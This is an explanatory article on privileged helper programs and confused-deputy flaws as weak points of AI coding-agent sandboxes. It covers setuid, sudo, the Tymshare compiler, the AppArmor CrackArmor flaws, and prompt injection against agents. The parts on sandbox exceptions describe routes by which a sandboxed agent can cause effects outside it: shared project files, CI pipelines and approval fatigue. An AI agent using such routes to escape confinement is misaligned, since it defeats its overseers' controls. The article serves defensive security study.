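# Privileged helper programs as the weak point of AI agent sandboxes

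## What privileged helpers are and where agent sandboxes need them

A privileged helper is a program that has more authority than its caller and uses it on the caller's behalf. Operating systems have relied on such programs since the days of shared machines, because users sometimes needed to do things that no administrator would let them do freely. The standard example is changing one's own password.

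AI agents have created a new use for privileged helpers. An agent that writes software often runs inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the code inside can reach. Few real programming tasks can be completed entirely inside a sandbox, so engineers add exceptions, meaning any routes by which sandboxed code can cause an effect outside it. An exception usually runs through a privileged helper, and a flaw in that helper can let code bypass the sandbox's limits even when the sandbox itself works as designed.

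### Unix accounts, root and the setuid bit

Unix, the operating system on which Linux and macOS are modelled, gives each user an account with a numerical user ID (*passwd(5)*, Linux man-pages). Every file carries the user ID of its owner, and every process (a running program) carries the user ID of whoever started it. Each file also has nine permission bits, which record whether its owner, members of its group and everyone else may read it, write to it or execute it as a program. When a process tries to open a file, the system compares the two user IDs and applies the matching bits, as Ritchie (1977) described in *On the Security of UNIX*.

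These checks do not restrict root, the administrator's account. A process running as root can read any file, write to almost any, and change file ownership. Dennis Ritchie, who co-wrote Unix, called the mere idea of such an account "a theoretical, and usually practical, blemish on any protection scheme."

Suppose a user, Alice, wants to change her password. The system keeps everyone's encrypted passwords in one file that only root may write to, because anyone who could write to it could replace any password, including root's. Each user should be able to change only their own entry, but the file's nine permission bits cannot express that rule because they apply to the whole file.

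Ritchie (1979), in the patent *Protection of data file contents*, describes a mechanism that uses an extra bit called setuid ("set user ID"). When someone runs a program whose setuid bit is on, the system gives the process the identity of the program's owner until the program ends. The patent's example is a file that records how much computer time each user has used. Users have a legitimate reason to read their own records but not anyone else's. The file's owner can supply a setuid program that reads the file for other people and returns only the record belonging to the person who ran it. Setuid was a simpler alternative to an existing, more general scheme that used elaborate lists to specify who may do what to which file. Ritchie calls that scheme too complex to have found wide acceptance.

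The password program, passwd, is a setuid program owned by root because, as Xinuos' *Understanding file protection* explains, it has to write to a file that only root can write. When Alice runs it, the process has an effective user ID, which governs access to files and is root's, and a real user ID, which is still Alice's. The program can tell from the real ID which entry she may change. It first asks for her old password, which Bellovin (2005) explained in a university lecture guards against someone doing permanent damage with minimal access, such as a passer-by at an unlocked terminal. The program then writes the new entry and exits, which ends its root authority.

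For those few moments, a process that Alice started could have rewritten any file on the machine. Only the code of passwd enforces the rule that she may change only her own password. The kernel, the core of the operating system, does not enforce it, so nothing beneath passwd would catch a mistake in that code. Bishop (1987), in *How To Write a Setuid Program*, therefore ranked setuid programs "among the most difficult programs to write." If a caller gets such a program to use its authority for the wrong purpose, the program is called a confused deputy.

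Setuid programs also tend to multiply. Bellovin's lecture goes on to describe a help desk whose staff must reset forgotten passwords. It proposes a second setuid-root program that checks whose password the staff member may change and then calls the first. *Who's behind the UNIX filesystem permission* (Horsfall, 2019) quotes a message from Doug McIlroy, a Bell Labs colleague of Ritchie's, who remembered one system with a hundred setuid-root programs.

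### Why agents run in sandboxes

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, borrow a short definition from the programmer Simon Willison: an agent is a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." For a coding agent the tools read files, edit them and run commands. Unless someone arranges otherwise, each command runs under the developer's own user ID and can touch whatever the developer can touch, including private keys and unrelated projects. This is ambient authority: authority a program has because of who it runs as, applied without the program choosing which permission it is using. (Some operating systems replace it with capabilities, unforgeable references that each name one object and grant the right to use it.)

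An agent also reads a lot of text written by strangers. Prompt injection is text in that material that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It can be in a source file comment or a project's documentation. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used general-purpose agents and found that all four are vulnerable because they put trusted and untrusted text into the same context, the running document from which the model works. Written safety rules are in that document too, and later text can override them. Pirch and colleagues also list malicious add-ons and flaws in the agent software among the dangers.

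In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) tested a purpose-built agent on GPT-5.1, a model now about a year old, running each scenario ten times without defences and ten times with them. Without defences, the agent followed instructions planted in repository files in 90% of runs, and it reached secrets stored in its environment in every run where the scenario tested for that. Ten runs cannot establish a rate for other agents or newer models, but they do show that the attack required no software vulnerability, because the agent followed the instructions it read using the authority it already had.

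A sandbox limits what an agent can do after a prompt injection, but it does not prevent the injection. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, takes the strict version of this view and treats the agent as an adversary with full control of everything inside the sandbox, regardless of why it turned hostile. An agent is usually not hostile, but a sandbox that depended on its good behaviour would add little protection.

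### What a sandbox is made of

Programs open files, start other programs and use the network by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel. Most sandboxes limit what those requests can do, and they usually combine several mechanisms.

Linux namespaces give a group of processes a private view of some part of the system. Inside a namespace, a process may see only the directories that the sandbox's launcher put there, or have no connection to the outside network. A file missing from the view has no path that the process could use to open it.

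A system-call filter is a short list of tests that the launcher installs in the kernel. The kernel runs these tests before each system call and refuses any call that fails. On Linux, the filter can check the type of call and its numerical arguments but cannot read file names, so it is better suited to blocking whole kinds of operation than to protecting particular files.

Landlock, part of the Linux kernel since 2021, covers that gap. An ordinary process can use it, without root privileges, to give up access to everything except the directories it lists. The restriction also applies to every program the process starts later, and newer versions can also restrict some network connections.

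On macOS the equivalent is a profile, a set of rules about which files, network connections and other services a program may use. The kernel checks the program's operations against the profile. Developers call this mechanism Seatbelt.

A virtual machine isolates the agent further by giving it a separate kernel that runs on simulated hardware. The agent's system calls go to that kernel, so a hostile agent must also break the virtual machine monitor, the program that simulates the hardware, to reach the host (the real machine). Amazon runs customers' code in stripped-down virtual machines (microVMs) for the same reason.

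Prasakis sorts the market along this line and finds that it is dominated by products that share the host's kernel or rely on a language's own runtime. These include the sandboxes built into Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build. Prasakis considers containers, which are packaged sets of Linux namespaces and related limits, weaker than microVMs, but does not judge whether Seatbelt is also weaker, because that depends on the attacks being considered.

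### What no_new_privs does to setuid programs

Setuid programs create two problems for anyone building a sandbox on Linux. If the sandboxed agent can start a setuid-root program, a process inside the sandbox runs as root. A user who can restrict a program's environment could also start a setuid program in conditions its author never planned for, where its checks might fail. For years kernel developers patched such cases one at a time. The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* gives examples of these fixes, including the rule that ordinary users may not change which directory a program sees as the top of the file system. Without that rule, a setuid program could read a counterfeit account file and treat it as real.

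The general fix is a setting called no_new_privs, available in Linux since version 3.5. Any process can turn it on for itself, and after that it cannot gain authority by starting a new program. A setuid program still starts, but it runs under the caller's user ID. Program files also cannot add Linux capabilities, the separate powers into which Linux divides root's authority (they share only a name with the capabilities mentioned above). Child processes inherit the setting, and no process can turn it off. The kernel requires it before an ordinary process can install a system-call filter or use Landlock.

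Inside such a sandbox, passwd is useless, and so is sudo, the setuid program administrators use to run commands as root. For an agent, that is nearly always the right outcome. But no_new_privs acts only when a process starts a new program. It doesn't restrict a daemon, a program that runs in the background and answers requests from other programs, if the daemon started outside the sandbox and already holds its authority. It also doesn't restrict a launcher while it uses root's powers to build the sandbox, because the launcher turns the setting on only when it has finished. Both kinds of privileged helper can still go wrong.

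### Where the sandbox needs exceptions

An agent with no way out of its sandbox would be secure but not very useful, since it could only edit files and run the tools already installed there. Goel lists the blocking of legitimate work among the drawbacks of sandboxing, and users seem to notice this. In a survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. The sample was informal, drawn from Prasakis's contacts, a start-up community and a university course, so the figure is weak evidence at best. But it suggests that vendors add exceptions because users abandon sandboxes that get in their way.

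The need for privilege begins before the agent runs. When a developer starts a session, some program must build the sandbox, set up the directories and put the agent inside. Creating namespaces normally requires root privileges. Many Linux systems let ordinary users create them within limits, but some administrators disable this, and then the launcher must be a setuid program or hold Linux capabilities.

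An agent may also need network access to read the online manual for a library it is using, and it cannot function without a connection if its model runs in a data centre. The usual helper is a proxy, a server that makes network requests for a client and can refuse some of them. The proxy checks each requested address against a list and forwards the requests that the list allows.

Installing packages is a special case of network access. An agent may need to download a missing library before a project's tests can pass. Companies often put their own package server between the sandbox and the public registries, so that the sandbox needs no other connection. That server must both accept requests from the sandbox and connect to the internet. OpenAI's July 2026 incident involved a server in this position.

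Credentials raise a different problem. An agent may need to upload finished work to the team's code-hosting service, which requires a secret token. If the developer puts the token in the sandbox, any command the agent runs can read it, as Goel's experiment showed. Alternatively, a helper outside the sandbox can hold the token and attach it to approved requests. The agent then never sees the token but can still get the helper to use it, so the helper has to distinguish an upload to the team's repository from an upload anywhere else.

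Some commands will not run inside the sandbox. For example, an agent may need Docker to test a program in a container, and Docker's daemon runs as root on a standard Linux installation. Many coding agents ask the developer to approve such a command, then run it outside the sandbox. Goel warns that people who approve many requests grow tired of reading them. Goel also describes how a sandboxed agent can act outside the sandbox remotely, by triggering the automated pipeline that tests and deploys a company's software. The pipeline typically holds production passwords and deployment rights that the sandbox withholds from the agent.

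The last exception is easy to miss. The agent edits a source file, and the developer then opens the project in an editor on the host and builds it. Prasakis's respondents complained that moving files between sandbox and host was cumbersome, and most products deal with this by sharing the project directory between the two. Editors, build tools and version-control programs read settings from project directories, and some of those settings cause them to run other programs, all with the developer's full authority. The agent only has to write a file, without sending a request, and a program outside the sandbox later acts on it. That program's author never thought of it as a privileged helper.

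### Four principles for judging a helper

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for mechanisms that protect information. More than forty years later, *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reprinted the original pages for a university security course. Four of the eight principles apply directly to privileged helpers.

Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. Saltzer and Schroeder applied this old advice to security because a mistake that opens an unwanted path to a file will not show up in normal use, since normal users do not try improper paths. Someone has to find it by inspecting the code line by line, which is practical only if there is little code.

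Complete mediation requires the system to check authority on every access to every object, so the system needs a foolproof way to identify where each request came from. Designers should also be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the facts may have changed since.

Under least privilege, every program and user works with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

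Under the less familiar principle of least common mechanism, designers should minimise the machinery that several users share and all depend on. Any shared part may carry information from one user to another, and it has to satisfy the most demanding of them. Saltzer and Schroeder prefer to put a new function in a library that each user runs separately, so that anyone who distrusts it can use something else.

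The password program has a small job and can check the caller's identity on every run. But it violates the principle of least privilege, because it needs to change only one line of one file and setuid gives it control of the whole machine. It is also necessarily a common mechanism, since every user depends on the same program and the same file. Saltzer and Schroeder would not have condemned it for this, because they offered their principles as warnings and wrote that a violation is a sign of possible trouble that calls for careful review. They also wrote that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and that tests of many large systems had shown that users could obtain information they had no right to.

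### The trusted computing base

Security engineers use the term trusted computing base for all the code that must work correctly for a security rule to hold. Code is "trusted" in this sense if its failure would make the rule fail, even if the code is unreliable.

Suppose an agent may not change any file outside its project directory. In a Linux sandbox with no exceptions, this rule depends on the kernel, the launcher and the policy that the launcher loads. If those are correct, the rule holds however hostile the agent is and whatever software it runs. If the agent can send requests to the Docker daemon, which can write anywhere on the disk, the rule also depends on the daemon, or a filter in front of it, refusing every request that would break the rule. The code that interprets the requests and the configuration that determines which ones to accept must then be correct too. Access to the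 daemon therefore adds a large program, written for another purpose, to the sandbox's trusted computing base, even though the sandbox itself has not changed.

The same reasoning applies to every exception. An exception lets sandboxed code cause some effect outside the sandbox, and unless all such effects are harmless, some code must separate the permitted ones from the rest. That code is part of the trusted computing base for the rule it enforces. How many rules it can break depends on its authority. A proxy that runs under its own account, with no access to the developer's files, puts only the network rule at risk. If the same proxy runs under the developer's account, an attacker who takes control of it also gets the developer's files, so the file rule now depends on the proxy too, even though the proxy's job doesn't involve files.

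Stronger isolation does not remove the need for privileged helpers. Moving an agent from a Landlock sandbox into a microVM prevents it from making system calls directly to the host kernel, but the agent still needs its proxy, its packages, a way to use the upload token, and a project directory that programs on the host can read.

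## The confused deputy in a 1970s compiler and in Linux AppArmor

The term confused deputy comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a paper about the loss of some billing records at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy placed the events about eleven years earlier and called the story "nearly true" because he had changed some inessential details. In March 2026, Linux developers published a fix for the same type of flaw in AppArmor, a part of the kernel that many containers and sandboxes rely on.

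### The Tymshare compiler

Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix does. Its Fortran compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.

Tymshare's engineers wanted to know which language features people used, so they made the compiler record statistics in a file in SYSX and built that file's name into the compiler. Because ordinary customers could not write to files in SYSX, the engineers gave the compiler a permission called a home files license, which let a program write to any file in its own directory.

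Tymshare also kept its billing records in SYSX. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had a license for that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

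### The repairs Hardy considered

Hardy considered three ways the compiler could check a file name before writing, and found problems with each. The compiler could refuse any file outside the customer's directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any file in SYSX, but the directory did not yet have that name when programmers wrote the debugging code, and some people had legitimate access to SYSX and might want their output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

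All of these checks put a partial copy of the system's access rules inside the compiler, where it soon goes out of date. The operating system already had the full rules, but it applied them to the compiler instead of the user who ran it.

Another approach is to apply least privilege and narrow the compiler's license, which reduces the damage but does not remove the flaw. Many systems attach an access list to each file, recording who may use it and how. Hardy left readers the exercise of showing that access lists do not solve the problem, and reminded them that the statistics file needs protection too. If Tymshare had withdrawn the license and put the compiler only on the statistics file's access list, the billing records would have been safe. But a customer could still have named the statistics file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler would have overwritten it.

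*ACLs Don't* (2009) argues more generally that access lists cannot give correct decisions when more than two parties take part in a request, because information needed for the decision is lost as one party passes a message to the next. At Tymshare, the operating system received the compiler's request to open the billing file but no information that a customer had chosen that file. *ACLs Don't* traces two common attacks on websites to the same error. One of them, cross-site request forgery, uses a hostile web page to make a visitor's browser send a request under the visitor's own login.

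Hardy also asked when the debugging code had become wrong, since it was correct at first and nobody had changed it. It became wrong when the engineers added the license. To notice this at the time, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, including those unrelated to statistics. A reviewer who read only the new statistics code would have found no mistake in it.

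Other programs had trouble too. Tymshare's rules for when a program could open a file kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each new permission opened holes in programs that had been secure, while programs with a legitimate need for access broke with each new restriction.

### Two sources of authority

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The customer lent the compiler their own authority by running it, and Tymshare's license gave it authority over SYSX. The compiler needed the license to write statistics and should have used only the customer's authority to write debugging output. But it could not specify which authority it was using when it asked to open a file, so the operating system granted the request if either was sufficient.

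Tymshare responded with a new system call that let a program select one of its two authorities, which Hardy described as switching hats. Under the customer's authority, a request to open the billing file would properly fail. This fixed the compiler, but some of Tymshare's applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had other kinds of authority that did not concern files. Hardy saw no obvious way to generalise the call, and the changes spread through the operating system. (Hardy's preferred repair was to have the customer pass a capability for the output file in place of its name.)

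The underlying condition is ambient authority. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone entitled to enter. Unix files work this way, since a program presents no specific credential to open one.

Ambient authority matters because a program that cannot distinguish its authorities cannot reserve each one for its proper purpose. As Miller and colleagues pointed out, the compiler did not have access that it should have lacked. It used legitimate access for the wrong purpose. (They told a simplified version, now common, in which writing the billing file is the compiler's own job. The diagnosis is the same.)

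Removing ambient authority does not fully prevent the problem. A program that holds separate permissions and tries each one until a request succeeds can still give someone access they should not have. Miller and colleagues therefore added a second condition, that the name of a resource should always be passed together with the permission to use it. At Tymshare, the customer supplied the name and the license supplied the permission, and the compiler first combined the two in its request.

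### Telling misuse from ordinary service

It is surprisingly hard to define a confused deputy without also describing every privileged helper that works as intended. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes between programs and AI agents, offers four conditions. For some object and some right over it, such as writing to a file:

- the user does not have the right;
- the deputy does have it;
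- the user sends the deputy a request;
- the deputy exercises the right as a consequence of that request.

The Tymshare compiler meets all four conditions, but so does the password program when Alice changes her own password. She isn't allowed to write to the password file, but passwd is, and it does so because she ran it. If the object is the whole file, as it is for Unix permissions, the definition covers legitimate use as well as misuse.

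*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) deals with this by adding the deputy's consent to its formal model. A programmer can mark code that is meant to act on someone else's behalf, and the paper's definition of an attack excludes marked code. In these terms, the author of passwd agreed to let it change a user's own entry at that user's request, but nobody at Tymshare agreed to let customers choose where in SYSX the compiler would write.

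Rajani and colleagues also distinguished two ways for an attacker to pick the target. In explicit designation, the attacker gives the deputy a name or reference for the target. In implicit designation, which is harder to prevent, the attacker only influences which of its own targets the deputy chooses. The Tymshare customer used explicit designation, and so does an attacker who exploits the AppArmor flaw.

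### What AppArmor does

AppArmor lets an administrator restrict an individual program by loading a profile into the kernel that lists the files, network access and Linux capabilities the program may use. These limits apply on top of the ordinary permission bits. Even a program that runs as root must stay within its profile, so an attacker who takes over a print server, for example, does not automatically gain control of the rest of the machine.

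The Linux kernel has included AppArmor since 2010. *CrackArmor*, by Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys, reports that Ubuntu, Debian and SUSE turn it on by default. Container systems use it as one layer of isolation. Ubuntu also uses it to control which programs may create user namespaces. An ordinary user can hold root-like powers inside a user namespace, and attackers use such namespaces to reach kernel code that ordinary users otherwise cannot.

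### A permission check on the wrong process

Administrators manage profiles through control files, which appear in the file system but store nothing on disk. When a process writes to one, the kernel treats the data as an instruction to load, replace or remove a profile. Only a suitably privileged process should be able to do this, but the permission bits let any user open the files for writing, as Ubuntu's *CrackArmor* (2026) explains.

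AppArmor's developers deliberately left the control files open to all. AppArmor can keep several separate sets of profiles, called policy namespaces, and some processes without root authority need to load profiles into them, so the developers could not reserve the files for root. Instead, the kernel checked permission when a process wrote data, by examining that process's privileges.

An ordinary user could open a control file but got an error when writing to it directly. On Unix, however, a process can pass an open file to another process by sending its file descriptor, the number that identifies the open file. If an ordinary user opened a control file, passed the descriptor to a privileged program and got that program to write a valid instruction, the kernel carried out the instruction because the writer was privileged.

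Passing an open file descriptor to another process is harmless for most files. The kernel checks permission when a process opens the file, so passing on the descriptor shares only access that the opener had. For this kind of reason, Miller and colleagues considered Unix file descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities. AppArmor's control files were different because opening one did not establish what the opener was allowed to do. The descriptor identified the file, but the permission came from whichever process wrote to it. As with the compiler, one party supplied the name and another supplied the permission.

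AppArmor checked every write, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires. The principle also requires identifying the source of each request, and AppArmor failed to do this because the writer's identity did not show who had chosen the file.

### How long it lasted and whom it affected

Abbasi dates the flaw to version 4.11 of the kernel, released in 2017. The developers trace it in their notes to a change that gave each policy namespace its own control files. But Ubuntu's list of affected releases goes back to 2014, so some of Ubuntu's kernels may have had the flaw before the main version of Linux did.

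Qualys counted more than 12.6 million business installations of Linux on which AppArmor was enabled by default. This figure measures how widely the vulnerable component was used, not how many machines attackers could have taken over. An attacker first had to be able to run programs on the machine. If the machine ran no containers, the attacker also needed a privileged program that could be made to do the writing.

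Qualys demonstrated the attack with su, a setuid program that starts a session under another account after checking that account's password. According to Ubuntu, this worked only for users whose own accounts had passwords. Background services usually run under accounts without passwords, so an attacker who had taken over such a service could not use su this way without knowing some account's password.

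A successful attacker could change AppArmor's rules for the whole machine. They could stop a chosen service, such as the one administrators use to log in remotely, by loading a profile that forbids everything, or remove a service's extra protection by removing its profile. Qualys also showed that an ordinary user could get around Ubuntu's restriction on user namespaces. None of this gave the attacker root directly, but it made further attacks possible.

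### The kernel fix and an earlier case

The kernel fix, which Keerthana K (2026, *apparmor*) adapted for older kernels, leaves the control files open to all users and the check at the time of writing. It also compares the process that writes with the process that opened the file. If the writer has privileges that the opener lacked, the kernel refuses the write.

The kernel compares the AppArmor profiles, user namespaces and Linux capabilities of the process that opened the control file and the process writing to it. For an instruction to take effect, the writer must still be allowed to manage profiles, and the opener must now have had at least as much authority as the writer. If an ordinary user opens a control file and a root process writes to it, the kernel refuses the write because root has Linux capabilities that the user lacked.

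The kernel did not have to collect new information to do this, because it already stored the opener's credentials with every open file. The AppArmor code had not used them. AppArmor's rules already controlled how a process confined by a profile could use a descriptor that another process had opened, but unconfined processes could pass descriptors without that check.

Kernel developers had fixed a similar mistake in 2012, five years before version 4.11. Linux represents each running process's memory as a file, and the kernel checked permission to change that memory when a process wrote to the file. Teo (2012), in *CVE request*, reported a fix that moved the check to when the file was opened. Cong Wang (2012), in the discussion */proc/[pid]/mem write implications*, identified the late check as the more fundamental vulnerability. After the fix, if a process kept the file open while the process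 whose memory it represented started a new program, it would go on reading the old program's memory. The developers accepted this side effect to keep the code simpler.

Moving the whole check to the time of opening would have been awkward for AppArmor, because the kernel receives a process's instruction only when the process writes it. Comparing the two processes added the missing check and kept the detailed one.

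Qualys (2026) sent its first batch of AppArmor findings to Ubuntu's security team and to the AppArmor developers at Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, on 10 July 2025. It received the first patches on 17 February 2026. The patches went through five versions and became public on 12 March, after an incomplete version delayed the release planned for 3 March. The Debian security tracker's entry for the confused-deputy flaw, *CVE-2026-23268*, now lists fixed kernels for every Debian release it covers.

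### The fixes to su and sudo

Ubuntu also changed two setuid programs. One was su, which in one of its modes failed to drop its Linux capabilities when it should have. Ubuntu's *USN-8091-1* (2026) describes this as "not a security issue by itself", and Ubuntu made the change as a precaution. The change makes su a much less useful deputy, because su no longer holds those capabilities when it writes data in that mode.

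Fixing su alone could not solve the problem, because an attacker could have used any other privileged program that they could induce to write. In *AppArmor user's please update your kernels immediately*, AppArmor's maintainer, John Johansen (2026), told users that only a new kernel or turning AppArmor off would fully address the danger.

A sandbox that uses no_new_privs should already have blocked the route through su, but not a route through a privileged program running outside the sandbox. Users of these sandboxes therefore needed the kernel update too.

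Sudo had a separate flaw that became dangerous in combination with AppArmor. When sudo emails a notice to an administrator, it gives up its root authority before starting the mail program. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35535* (2026), sudo did not treat a failure of this step as fatal, so it could start the mail program with root authority. The step normally succeeds, but an attacker who could load AppArmor profiles could make it fail, and could then become root if the machine's mail program trusted certain user-supplied settings. Qualys demonstrated this with Postfix, which Ubuntu does not install by default. The fix prevents sudo from starting the mail program with root authority when the step fails.

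Giving up root before starting another program is a Unix version of Tymshare's hat switch. Sudo's programmers had chosen the right authority for the job, but sudo continued after the switch failed. Sudo-rs, a newer version written in Rust, was not affected because its developers had decided that it would not send email.

### One confused deputy among nine flaws

Qualys published nine AppArmor flaws under the name CrackArmor. Developers fixed them with eleven patches, each with its own number in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. Only one patch, CVE-2026-23268, concerns the confused deputy. The others correct programming errors in the code that reads, stores and deletes profiles.

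Several of those are memory errors. One made the kernel read past the end of a buffer, which could reveal up to 64 kilobytes of kernel memory. Another let the kernel write to memory it had already released, and Qualys used this to change the kernel's temporary copy of the account file and become root. A third made the kernel release the same memory twice, which Qualys exploited on Debian, also to become root. Others are of different kinds. For example, removing a profile with too many layers nested inside it could exhaust the kernel's working space and crash the machine.

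Some reports nevertheless called the whole set confused-deputy flaws. The Hacker News' *Nine CrackArmor Flaws* called them "nine confused deputy vulnerabilities", and Abbasi's summary for Qualys also used the term in the plural. The confusion is understandable because, on a machine without containers, an ordinary user had to exploit the confused deputy first to load profiles and reach the faulty code. Ubuntu says none of the other flaws were exploitable on such machines without it.

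The distinction matters in practice when a machine runs a container from an image that an attacker controls, because the attacker can then reach the other flaws without help from a privileged program outside the kernel. Ubuntu warned that this might allow an escape from the container, although nobody had demonstrated one when it published its advice. Hardening su and sudo does not help in this case, and Ubuntu recommended the kernel update as the only remedy.

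The two kinds of flaw also need different defences. A memory-safe language would probably have stopped the kernel from reading past the buffer or freeing memory twice, but it would not have prevented the confused deputy, because that code ran as written and checked the privileges of the wrong process.

### The two cases compared

| | Tymshare compiler | AppArmor control files |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The Fortran compiler | A privileged program, su in Qualys's demonstration |
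| Caller | A customer allowed to run the compiler | A local user without special privileges |
| What the caller supplied | The name of the billing file | An open descriptor for a control file, and the instruction to write |
| Misused authority | The license to write to any file in SYSX | The privilege to manage AppArmor profiles |
| Proper use of that authority | Recording statistics | Changing profiles on an administrator's behalf |
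| Missing information | Which of its two authorities the compiler meant to use | Whether the process that opened the file had the writer's privileges |
| Repair | A system call for selecting one authority | A comparison of the writer's privileges with the opener's |

The compiler's developers designed it to write in SYSX, so with enough care they could have foreseen that a customer might name a file there. The developers of su had no reason to think about AppArmor. Their program wrote its output to a descriptor supplied by the caller, as Unix programs often do, and the kernel turned that output into a change of security policy. Someone reading su's source code would not have seen the danger without also knowing how AppArmor's control files worked.

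The two cases also differ in who opened the file. The AppArmor attacker opened the control file, so the kernel had a record of a process without the necessary privileges and could use it in the repair. At Tymshare, the compiler opened the billing file itself, under its own license, and the check at opening succeeded. Comparing the opener with the writer would not have helped either, because the compiler was both and the customer had supplied only a name.

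## Setuid programs and the flaws found in sudo

The password program does one job, while sudo runs any command that its configuration permits. *sudo-rs Headed to Ubuntu* (Aas, 2025) describes sudo as a 1980s development of su. Su opens a whole session under another account, whereas sudo runs a single command and applies detailed rules about who may run which one.

Sudo helps administrators follow the principle of least privilege. An employee who has to restart a web server can get permission to run only that command, without learning the root password, and sudo logs each use. The security researcher Rich Mirch (2025), in *Sudo host option elevation of privilege*, gives these as the reasons organisations use it. But sudo itself runs with full root privileges, even when the command is minor.

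### Reading the request as root

Administrators write sudo's rules in a file called sudoers. A rule names a user, the machines where it applies, the accounts the user may act as and the permitted commands, optionally with specific arguments. Before sudo can check Alice's request against these rules, it has to interpret her options, separate the command from its arguments and find the program she means.

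Sudo is a setuid program owned by root, so it runs with root's authority from its first instruction. It therefore parses a user's request as root, before it has checked whether that user may do anything. In a standard installation, anyone can start sudo, including users whom sudoers doesn't mention. Sudo will refuse them, but it must read their input first, and a bug in the code that reads it can let them gain root access anyway.

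As a precaution, sudo can give up root temporarily while it reads, but this offers limited protection. Unix keeps a real, an effective and a saved user ID for each process. A program gives up root temporarily by moving it from the effective ID to the saved ID, and can restore it later. To give up root permanently, it must remove root from all three. The temporary method protects against some of the program's own mistakes, such as opening a file that the caller isn't allowed to read, but an attacker who takes over the process can restore root. Sudo can't use the permanent method at this stage because it needs root again to run the permitted command.

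### Why giving up root is difficult

*Setuid Demystified* (Chen, Wagner and Dean, 2002) examined the system calls that programs use to change their user IDs on Linux, Solaris and FreeBSD. The most confusing call was `setuid`, the only one that the 1988 POSIX standard for Unix systems covered. On Linux and Solaris, it replaced all three user IDs (real, effective and saved) if the effective ID was root's, and only the effective ID otherwise. On FreeBSD, it replaced all three in both cases. The call returned the same success code every time, so a program could not tell from the result whether it had permanently given up its authority.

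Chen and colleagues first worked out the rules by reading kernel source code, which was slow and error-prone. They then wrote a program that put a process into each possible combination of user IDs, tried each possible call and recorded the resulting combination. User IDs on Linux were 32-bit numbers, so three of them have 2⁹⁶ combinations, too many to try, but the kernel treats all ordinary users alike. For a process that only switches between root and one other account, each ID either is root's or isn't, which leaves 2³ = 8 combinations. Their program could map the results in a few seconds.

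The map revealed errors in the manuals. According to Red Hat's page for the equivalent group call, the kernel checked the caller's effective group ID, but it actually checked the user ID. Linux, which keeps a fourth user ID for file access, also had a bug. After a certain series of calls, a process that had removed root from the other three IDs could still open files as root.

Such confusion had already caused vulnerabilities. The mail server Sendmail was once a setuid-root program that gave up root before carrying out risky instructions from users. A bug in older Linux kernels let a user start Sendmail without the capability that governs changes of user ID. Sendmail's call to give up root then changed only the effective ID but still reported success, so an attacker who later took over the process could restore root from the saved ID.

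Sendmail's developers later stopped installing it as a setuid-root program and gave it only the privileges of a special group. This sensible change broke the code for giving up privileges. Sendmail used the same kind of call to give up the group, but that call cleared all three group IDs only for a process with root privileges. Sendmail no longer had those, so the group remained in the saved ID.

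Chen and colleagues advised programmers to use a newer call that sets all three IDs explicitly, and to drop group privileges before user privileges. The program should then check that the IDs have changed and that an attempt to regain root fails. Twenty-four years later, the sudo flaw used in the AppArmor attacks was that sudo did not stop when such a step failed. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, classifies it as an error in dropping privileges.

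### A memory error open to every local user

Qualys reported CVE-2021-3156 in January 2021 and named it Baron Samedit. It is the plainest example of the danger in reading requests as root.

Sudo can run a command through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Shells give some characters a special meaning, so sudo puts a backslash before each one to make the shell treat it as ordinary text. The rules in sudoers are written without these backslashes, so sudo's policy code removes them before checking the rules. Sudo's *Buffer overflow in command line unescaping* explains that when an argument ended in a lone backslash, this code read past the end of the argument and kept copying what followed, writing beyond the memory that sudo had set aside for the result.

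Normally this could not happen, because sudo had already put a second backslash before any that the user typed. But sudo also has a mode called sudoedit, for editing protected files, and that mode wrongly accepted an option intended for running a shell. Sudo then had no command to run, so it added no backslashes. It still stripped them, because the stripping code checked only whether the shell option was on. That code was written on the assumption, nearly always true, that sudo had added backslashes whenever the option was on.

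*A major vulnerability in Sudo* (Edge, 2021) calls the result ideal for an attacker, who could choose both the length and the content of the data that sudo wrote out of bounds. Anyone able to run programs on the machine could use this to run code as root, without a password or an entry in sudoers, because the error came before sudo evaluated the rules. A coding agent that runs commands under an ordinary account could do the same unless its sandbox blocks access to sudo or uses no_new_privs to stop sudo from gaining root privileges.

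According to SecAlerts' *CVE-2021-3156* (2021), a developer introduced the error in July 2011, and it affected sudo's default configuration. It therefore lasted about nine and a half years. GCVE (2021) lists it as actively exploited.

The developers fixed both parts of the flaw, and either fix alone would have blocked the attack. Sudoedit now rejects the shell option, and the code that strips backslashes now checks whether sudo is running a command and handles a final backslash correctly.

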